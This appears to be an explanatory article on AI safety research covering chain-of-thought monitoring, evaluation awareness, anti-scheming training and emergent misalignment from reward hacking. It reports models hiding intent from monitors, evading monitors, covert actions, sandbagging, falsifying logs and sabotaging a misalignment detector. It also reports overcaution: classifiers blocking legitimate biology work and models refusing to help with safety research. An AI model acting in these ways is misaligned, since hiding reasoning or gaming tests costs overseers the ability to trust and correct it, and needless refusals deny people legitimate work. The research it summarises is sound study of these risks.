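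The biology programme started later than the first announcement suggested. In June, Anthropic wrote that some biomedical researchers would be able to join "in the coming weeks". By September, it had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, but had not yet opened enrolment to scientists generally, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Life scientists could apply by the time Mythos 5.2 was released.

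For biologists, this delay was arguably a bigger loss than the false alarms. Anthropic reported in June that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design by around ten times. Anthropic sells the model, so the figure deserves some caution, but its *Claude accelerates protein design* describes further results from its Mythos and Opus models. The paper also acknowledges that Anthropic blocked life-science research in its most capable model. Anthropic's own staff could therefore do work with Mythos that most outside scientists couldn't.

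### The case for blocking broadly

Anthropic argues that broad blocking let it release Fable 5 earlier. It estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. By this argument, even the blocked biologists lost nothing compared with a delay, because they would have been using an Opus model either way, and programmers, lawyers and everyone else got a better model sooner.

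This argument is strong if waiting was the only alternative. The timing supports it somewhat, because the improved classifier arrived about two months after launch. But Anthropic could have launched with a narrower classifier and accepted more risk. Whether that would have been reasonable depends on how many dangerous requests the narrower classifier would have missed, and Anthropic hasn't published that number.

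Some critics objected that the classifiers blocked legitimate research. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An earlier release partly answers this objection, because the restrictions were meant to be temporary and Anthropic did loosen some of them.

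The early release doesn't answer the objection to secretly weakening answers, because Anthropic could have released the model just as early with a visible fallback for frontier model development, as its quick reversal showed. Making the fallback visible directly addresses Lambert's complaint about a model becoming less intelligent without the user knowing. But it doesn't help scientists outside the access programme, whose professional biology questions to Fable 5.1 still go to an Opus model.

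## Grading that reaches the chain of thought

The classifiers on Fable 5 screen the model's inputs and outputs. Developers can also have a monitor, usually another language model, read the chain of thought in between. If a coding agent deletes a failing test, for example, it could be honestly tidying up or cheating, and the chain of thought may be the only evidence of which.

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives two reasons why a chain of thought can be informative. The first, necessity, is that any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. To build on a result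 from a late layer, the model has to write it down as a token and read it again.

The other reason is propensity, which means that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could do the task without it. Propensity is less dependable, because training can change a habit without making the model less able to do the task. But it is the only thing a monitor can rely on for simple misbehaviour, such as falsely reporting that a job is finished, because that takes hardly any reasoning.

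### Why grading can make the text less informative

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually rewards the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The chain of thought affects the reward only by helping to produce that result, so the model gains nothing by leaving its intentions out. This changes if a grader reads the chain of thought and penalizes some of its contents.

Suppose a program that passes the tests earns 1 point, even if it cheats, and the grader deducts half a point whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating. On a problem the model can't solve, an honest failure earns 0, cheating and mentioning it earns 0.5, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so the highest reward goes to the behaviour that a monitor is least likely to catch.

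According to the summary quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that training a chain of thought to meet specific criteria may improve performance in the short run, but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong pressure of this kind on frontier models.

Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile for several reasons besides direct grading. Rewards for the final answer can also change the chain of thought, because many of the same weights produce both. People who see the reasoning while they rate answers may favour answers with pleasant reasoning, and a reward model can learn that preference. With much more reinforcement learning, the chain of thought could drift away from ordinary language. Models with new architectures might reason without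 writing anything down.

Some safety methods deliberately grade a model's reasoning. SAVeR², for example, rewards a model for considering safety. But safe-sounding reasoning is weaker evidence that a model is safe when training has directly rewarded the model for sounding safe.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's actions from what the monitor can see. This depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model reasoned honestly in French, a monitor that couldn't read French would learn nothing from it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same metric but treats monitorability as a property of the model alone. Measuring it still requires choosing a monitor, and the paper checks some of its results with a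 second one.

A chain of thought doesn't have to be complete for a monitor to follow it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation.

To test a monitor, researchers need to know what the model did without relying on its chain of thought. OpenAI's 13 evaluations do this in three ways:

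- Intervention tests change the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For example, one version of a multiple-choice question might include a hint that a Stanford professor chose D.
- Process tests use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts listed three ways to work it out. A model that gets the answer right almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the text.
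- Outcome-property tests concern behaviour that researchers can establish from the result. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes every test, the model must have subverted the tests, and the monitor has to find evidence of this.

The basic metric is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

Among transcripts that have the property, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share that the monitor flags. Among transcripts that lack it, the true negative rate (TNR) is the share that the monitor doesn't flag. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 dishonest transcripts and doesn't flag 180 of 200 honest ones, its score is TPR × TNR = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all transcripts at random scores about 0.25.

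Guan and colleagues chose this metric because models misbehave at different rates. A monitor with a TPR and TNR of 0.99 scores 0.98 whether half of the transcripts contain misbehaviour or 1% do. This makes the metric good for comparing models but worse for judging how useful a monitor would be in practice. At the 1% rate, half of this monitor's flags would be false alarms.

Intervention tests need a modified formula, because a model might have chosen D without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines an outcome as caused by an intervention only if it would not have occurred otherwise, and researchers generally can't establish that for a single answer. They can, however, estimate a minimum for the whole set. Let p₀ be the share of answers that match the hint when the model doesn't see it, and p₁ the share when it does. The hint must account for at least this fraction of the matching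 answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model guesses among four options when it has no hint, so p₀ = 0.25. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so p₁ = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. R is then 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71.

Now let m be the share of these matching answers that the monitor flags. The score is

g-mean² = min(m/R, 1) × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀).

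TNR₁ is the share of non-matching answers that the monitor doesn't flag when the model is given the hint, and TNR₀ is the share of all answers it doesn't flag when the model isn't given the hint. If m is 0.60, TNR₁ is 0.81 and TNR₀ is 1, then m/R is 0.85, the square root is 0.9, and the score is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765.

This formula can overstate a monitor's sensitivity. The model in the example was following the hint in 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of its matching answers, but a monitor gets a perfect sensitivity score if it flags 71% of them. The gap closes if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, which is why Guan and colleagues suggest open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones.

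### Reasoning length and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's research summary *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes most frontier reasoning models of the time as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have favoured OpenAI's models over the three from other companies.

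Guan and colleagues also tracked monitorability during the reinforcement learning of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then mostly stayed level, apart from a large drop midway through the Codex Max run. It also tended to rise and fall with the length of the reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning at this scale doesn't meaningfully reduce monitorability, though they base this on only two runs.

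On a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), o3's monitorability score fell late in training, but this did not reflect a real loss of monitorability. By then, the intervention had almost no effect on the model, so the monitor had hardly any sandbagging to detect. The scoring method still kept every question on which the intervention seemed to have some effect, and about half the questions pass this check by chance when the true effect is zero.

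Guan and colleagues corrected the method by using 60% of the samples to choose the questions and the other 40% to calculate the score. This prevents the same lucky samples from both getting a question selected and inflating its measured effect. With the new method, too few questions qualify late in training for a reliable score, so OpenAI wouldn't report one.

To check that the tests could detect damage, the team trained two models about the size of o4-mini to be less monitorable. When the reward penalised informative reasoning in general, the overall score dropped sharply. When it penalised only three topics, just one of the 13 evaluations showed a small drop, perhaps because those topics rarely came up in training. A large fall in the overall score is therefore good evidence of damage, but a steady score is weak evidence against damage to a narrow part of the reasoning.

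### The cost of keeping a model monitorable

A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. To study this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100 and compared them at equal levels of capability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor.

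The small model needs more computation to produce its answer. If a developer spent that computation on longer reasoning by the large model instead, the answers would be slightly better but harder to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and the slight loss of capability that come with choosing the small model. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

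Keeping graders away from the chain of thought has a drawback too, because developers lose a way to correct bad reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think supervising the reasoning could plausibly make models substantially safer. They suggest that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

Developers can get more information with less computation by asking follow-up questions, which add computation only when they are asked. After a model answers, the developer asks something like "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way?" and gives the monitor the chain of thought that the model writes in response. OpenAI found that this improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Giving the monitor the follow-up answer without the new chain of thought helped less.

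### Accidental grading at Anthropic

A rule against grading the chain of thought can be hard to follow because a large training run uses many tasks and graders. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to some of their graders.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a technical error that gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a training task). The affected tasks were graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

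A grader's score doesn't necessarily depend on the chain of thought, even when the grader has access to it. A program that checks the total in a spreadsheet gives the same reward whatever the model wrote beforehand. But in some cases the graders included preference models, which evaluate text more broadly and might well give a lower score for a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

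Mythos Preview did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't relying on a hidden meaning in the exact wording. But in SHADE-Arena, an evaluation that gives a model a secret side task, it completed the task undetected about 3.8% of the time when reasoning at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers this a modest but notable sign that the model has more control over what its chain of thought contains. Neither test shows what effect the error had, because Anthropic had no version of the model trained without the error.

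Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* focuses more on how the error happened than on its effect on these models. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's chain of thought in far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its processes after discovering it. Opus 4's reasoning had also reached the graders, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to prevent this.

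Redwood estimates that someone could probably have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of the examples contained a chain of thought, the chance of finding none in 100 is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would almost certainly have missed it. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic check that changes only the chain of thought and tests whether the reward changes.

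Redwood praises Anthropic for disclosing the problem and notes that the company's safety case for Mythos Preview doesn't rely much on reading the chain of thought. But Redwood worries that similar mistakes will become more dangerous as models become more capable and do more of the development work themselves. The criticism is reasonable even if the 8% of episodes did no harm, because Anthropic didn't notice the error until it had affected three models.

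### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought when it built a system to detect such grading and ran it on past training runs. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and says GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

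OpenAI staff shared an early draft of this account with Redwood Research, which mostly agreed with its conclusions in a review. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (the records of the model's attempts). This share isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 8%, because the damage also depends on how much the chain of thought changed the graders' scores.

OpenAI's main evidence is that access to the chain of thought made no easily measured difference to the grader's rewards, and that monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, presumably with the error corrected, and the score didn't change. This comes closest to a fair paired comparison, but OpenAI didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

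Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence, enough to remove about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes only those trajectories. The model could learn to stop mentioning this desire without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score might stay the same. The targeted experiment by Guan and colleagues makes this more plausible, since 12 of their 13 evaluations missed the narrow damage.

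In Redwood's scenario, the grader would penalise 1.5% × 0.1% of trajectories, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Even 15 in a million may be a lot of training, because Redwood guesses that the full run might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 15 millionths of that is 150 million.

The comparison of graders isn't sensitive enough to rule this out. Graders with and without access to the chain of thought agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If those two disagreed 3% of the time, for example, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the chain of thought could easily go unnoticed.

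OpenAI ran separate experiments on how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one put pressure on more samples than the accidental grading affected in any released model. Redwood finds these experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might stop mentioning bad goals after much less training than it takes to change its general tone.

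Redwood puts the chance that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying goals at roughly 3%. Even if it did, a monitor would probably catch the model planning a harmful action. The bigger problem would be losing early evidence that the model had bad goals. Redwood adds that its assessment depends partly on trusting OpenAI, and that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

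Even if developers prevented accidental grading, training could still affect the chain of thought in other ways. Redwood suspects that two of these may matter more than accidental grading. Rewards for final answers can also change the reasoning, and models can be trained on the outputs of earlier models. Anthropic's report gives an example of the latter. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

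### The decrease in GPT-6 Astra

In its tests, OpenAI found a much clearer loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's report of "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs don't fully explain the difference.

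OpenAI also found that Astra could evade its monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when testers told it to. The company saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the distinction between necessity and propensity, because on easy tasks a model can leave out its reasoning without doing worse.

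Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. A model can evidently behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to monitor. Better behaviour can also make monitorability harder to measure, because there are fewer cases of misbehaviour to test on.

None of these findings identifies a cause, because Astra and Sol differ in too many ways.

### Training for monitorability

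Developers have mostly tried to protect the chain of thought by not training it directly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to make it more informative through training. They started with three models whose reasoning had become less informative after different kinds of training. One had been rewarded for shorter reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on invented documents about monitoring.

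The researchers didn't want to reward the model for helping a particular monitor, because the model might learn to evade that monitor instead. They used mutual information, which measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for the pair zᵢ and oᵢ is

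rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

Here π(oᵢ | x, z) is the probability the model gives to output oᵢ after chain of thought z, and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after the others.

Suppose the model writes four chains of thought for a multiple-choice question, and one leads to the single-token answer C. If C has a probability of 0.8 after that chain and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others, the average is 0.25 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If C has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward is 0, because reading this particular chain doesn't help predict the answer.

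A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model if the outputs that follow a given chain of thought change by more than a set amount. They also focus training on the less informative chains of thought, so that the model can't raise the average just by improving the ones that are already clear.

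The table gives results for GPT-OSS-120B, the model trained to reason briefly. Another language model scored its chains of thought from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. The last two columns show results for GPT-OSS-120B after training for monitorability.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Loss recovered (%) | Token savings kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3 | 80.2 |
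| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4 | 82.2 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6 | 72.5 |

The loss of monitorability was small, and on the AIME mathematics problems the training recovered less than a quarter of it. The paper's claim to recover "most or all" of the loss is too strong for these results.

The damage was much worse in the model trained against a monitor. It cheated on 86.3% of its programming problems, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After training for monitorability, the model cheated on 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating while wrongly flagging 3.9% of the attempts without cheating.

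Without the penalty on changing outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the other attempts. Multiplying the average share of cheating caught by the average share of other attempts not flagged gives a g-mean² of about 0.44 for this version and 0.36 for the version with the penalty. A developer choosing by monitorability alone would have picked the version without the penalty, even though only 20.7% of its programs were correct, compared with 48.6% with the penalty.

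The model trained on documents about monitoring was a customer-service assistant that denied product defects. After the training, its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of conversations involving a defect, and the share of denials that the monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. In this case and the programming one, the training made the model more honest as well as easier to monitor. The added honesty is a welcome side effect, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the benefit came from revealing the old behaviour and how much from replacing it.

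Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three safety benchmarks, monitors reading a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning became 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether its answer would be safe. In another experiment, GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought became roughly twice as long, so the method may also raise running costs.

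It isn't yet clear whether the method would work on frontier models that have become harder to monitor without anyone intending it, or how long the gains would last. A developer who trained for monitorability before the final round of reinforcement learning could lose some of the benefit in that round, and Anwar and colleagues leave this for future work.

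## Safety training and what later tests can show

Training can change both what a model writes in its chain of thought and how it behaves in tests. Developers usually judge safety training by testing the model before and after. If the model misbehaves less often afterwards, the training may have improved its behaviour in general, or mainly in situations that resemble the training examples or the tests. The narrower improvement would help users much less.

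One possible cause of such a narrow improvement is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test.

### How two different models can get the same score

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Let w be the share of tests it recognises and u the rate at which it misbehaves in the rest. Testers will then measure a misbehaviour rate of

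m = (1 − w)u.

The table uses invented numbers.

| | Tests recognised, w (%) | Misbehaviour in unrecognised tests, u (%) | Measured misbehaviour, m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| After training that improves behaviour | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| After training that only improves recognition | 90 | 20 | 2 |

Both kinds of training cut the measured rate of misbehaviour from 10% to 2%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the rate users see falls from 20% to 4% with one kind of training and stays at 20% with the other. Where the rate in real use does fall, it falls by 16 points, twice the 8-point drop measured in the test.

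A narrow improvement doesn't require evaluation awareness, though. If all the safety examples are chats, a model may learn to behave well in chats without changing how it behaves when it writes software.

### Training models not to scheme

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for such behaviour, worked with OpenAI on a way to train it out of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Apollo Research described the work in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), and OpenAI described it in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). As a proxy for scheming, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

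Deliberative alignment teaches a model to read a set of written rules and reason about them before it acts. The main rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, and to refuse openly and alert people if it can't comply. OpenAI wanted the model to learn principles because simply training against deception might teach it to deceive more carefully.

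The training covered a narrow set of situations in which the model had a reason to break rules secretly. The 26 tests covered much more, including sabotage and sandbagging, and different researchers built them independently of the training material.

| Share of samples (%) | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13.0 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| Stated evaluation awareness | 2.3 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 |

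Covert actions became about thirty times rarer, but some serious cases remained. The model sometimes acted covertly without considering the rules, and sometimes did so despite considering them. Very rarely, it made up new principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

After the training, the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. To find out whether such statements affect behaviour, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought. The model took covert actions more often when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models' increased awareness of being tested.

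The researchers also tested anti-scheming training on a model that was already misaligned. They first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which made it more likely to act covertly even in unrelated tasks. Anti-scheming training largely suppressed the goal, though red-teaming still found cases where the model pursued it. This was a fairly easy test because the researchers had not made the model resist the training.

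Later training on skills such as coding slightly weakened the effect of safety training. The rate of covert actions by o4-mini rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. Apollo Research noticed that the model had begun to follow the rules slightly less strictly.

### Awareness from capability training

Training for capabilities can also raise evaluation awareness. Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from a reinforcement learning run aimed only at improving capabilities. Stated awareness in the alignment tests rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, a much larger increase than anti-scheming training caused in either model.

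OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, explains that this run was part of o3's training. Metagaming means reasoning about how someone might reward, grade or monitor the model, outside the story the task presents. It became more common during the run in tests of both engineering ability and alignment. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant. OpenAI suggests that metagaming is broadly useful for earning high rewards, so reinforcement learning may favour it.

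As awareness of being tested rose, misaligned actions stayed about as common or became more common in many of the alignment tests. A model can recognise a test and still guess wrongly which behaviour will pass it. Awareness probably improves scores mainly when a model has also learned what its testers want, which safety training teaches. If so, the effect of awareness depends on safety training, and measuring either alone would miss this.

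The released o3 stated awareness in only 2.3% of samples, so some later stage of its training must have made such statements rarer. It's unclear whether that stage also made the model worse at recognising tests. The table shows how metagaming and misaligned actions in two of the tests changed between the end of the capability run and release.

| Test | Metagaming, end of run (%) | Metagaming, release (%) | Misaligned actions, end of run (%) | Misaligned actions, release (%) |
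|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |
| Sandbagging | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |

After alignment training, the model almost stopped both metagaming and misbehaving in the log test. But OpenAI can't yet tell whether it now behaves well for the intended reasons or has merely stopped writing out its thoughts about the grader. In the sandbagging test, the rates of both metagaming and misbehavior rose. Training directly against thoughts about the grader would be risky because, like grading the chain of thought, it could reduce monitorability.

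### Awareness that a model doesn't state

Counting how often a model says it is being tested is an unreliable way to measure how often it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared three measures of this recognition on six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

The researchers built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair matched except that one presented the task as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. Averaging the differences in the model's activations across the pairs gave a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. The researchers then tested whether this direction could tell real ChatGPT conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty.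 At the best layer of every model, it ranked a random conversation and a random MASK question in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This doesn't prove that the models recognised a test, because the conversations and the MASK questions also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that the matched pairs make such differences unlikely to dominate the probe. But they used the matched pairs to build the direction and then applied it to unmatched prompts, where it could still respond to style.

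GPT-5.4 scored the models' answers to 1,000 MASK questions for stated awareness of being tested, from 0 (none) to 3 (the model adapts its answer to the test). In every model, at least 93.9% of answers scored 0. The probe barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The rank correlation between its scores and the stated-awareness scores stayed below 0.19, and in most models it was no better than with a random direction.

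For the last measure, steering, the researchers pushed the activations towards the evaluation side. This raised the average score for stated awareness by up to 1.5 points in one model but only 0.2 in another. So the direction can affect what a model states, even though it doesn't predict ordinary statements.

Heidari and colleagues repeated the measurements at each stage of training for two Olmo 3 models. The table gives the percentage of answers with any sign of awareness (a score of 1 or more) and with explicit awareness (2 or 3).

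| Stage | 7 billion weights, any sign | 7 billion weights, explicit | 32 billion weights, any sign | 32 billion weights, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Preference tuning | 2.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reasoning training | 3.2 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

Heidari and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning increases stated awareness. But the whole increase comes from answers with a score of 1, which the scoring guide describes as weak or ambiguous. Explicit statements became rarer, although the numbers are very small. In the larger model, they fell from 16 answers in 3,000 to 4. The probe supports the conclusion better, because it separated the two kinds of prompt much better after fine-tuning and its performance stayed about the same from then on. These results don't isolate the effect of safety training,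 because fine-tuning also taught the models to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

### An evaluator that gave no assessment

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model stated its awareness too often. The evaluator was Apollo Research, and the model was Claude Opus 4.6. The original account is a short statement, co-written by Apollo, in the system card Anthropic published in February 2026.

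Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary testing, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. According to the statement, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

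Awareness and lack of time were therefore both reasons for the decision. With several more months, Apollo might have built tests that the model was less likely to recognise. The statement doesn't include the rate of awareness, so it doesn't establish a threshold for too much awareness.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility of a test less often than recent models had, but was still good at telling tests from real use. Apollo described the level of stated awareness as high but didn't compare it with other models, so both findings can be right. A fall in stated awareness isn't necessarily good news for testers, because a model that mentions tests less often may still recognize them.

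Models can learn about tests from published research. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in the format of a well-known experiment from December 2024. The model's answer didn't mention the experiment, but a tool that translates activations into text produced descriptions of the experiment's fictional company. One precaution is to use older models. In a later study of safety training, Anthropic mostly used models whose pretraining had finished before it published the test scenario. The scenario couldn't have been in those models' pretraining data, though they might still treat it as contrived.

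Safety training can make it harder to improve tests. Opus 4.6 refused a request to help make test prompts more realistic, and earlier Claude models had similarly refused safety research for the UK AI Security Institute.

### Good behaviour in chats and misbehaviour in agent tasks

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) investigates what else a model learns when training rewards reward hacking.

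Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe how researchers first told a model about several hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks would work. The model learned to use them and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model, when asked to help with code for the study itself, produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

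Anthropic then gave the model standard safety training based on human feedback. Afterwards it seemed aligned in chats but remained misaligned in programming work. According to chrisg777's notes, which have the same title as the paper, the result was the same whether the safety training came before or after the reinforcement learning.

*Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), measures a similar pattern. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of ordinary helpful answers and code with deliberate security flaws, then asked general questions such as how to make a quick buck. They asked the same questions again with a system prompt that requested answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data.

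| Misaligned answers (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, any mix up to 90% flawed code | under 0.4 | under 2.1 |
| Code-like format, 20% flawed code | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| Code-like format, 90% flawed code | 25.0 | 43.3 |

A developer who ran only the standard questions would have approved nearly all of these models. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the flawed code and then on harmless chats, which is closer to ordinary safety training. After 10,000 chats, the models passed the standard test but still misbehaved when the prompt contained coding cues. An association between code and bad behaviour that the chats didn't change is enough to produce this, even if the models can't recognise a test.

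### Remedies for the gap

The most direct remedy is to make safety training more varied. According to notes by chrisg777, the misalignment went away when MacDiarmid and colleagues added agent-style scenarios to the safety training. But chrisg777 adds that those scenarios may have shown the model what the tests would be like. If so, the result is partly another case of a model doing well on what it had practised.

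Another remedy is inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that hacking is allowed. A model that hacks with permission isn't learning to defy its instructions, so it is less likely to start misbehaving in other ways. The headline in The Decoder suggests that strictly forbidding hacks had the opposite effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), an independent replication with an open-source training environment, found that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment. Training on tasks where the hacks didn't work also reduced it.

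Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting prevented misalignment on standard questions, but some remained when a prompt resembled the one used for inoculation, even if the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Those conditions are closer to how Anthropic has used the method in production, so the problem may be milder there.

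How often reward hacking causes broad misalignment is less certain. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute got open models to hack consistently, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. In one of their most misaligned runs, a small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts on one test but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. Some of the misalignment may be unrelated to hacking, because a control model without access to the hacks also drifted towards misalignment. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a model that learned to hack in particular contexts without becoming more broadly misaligned.

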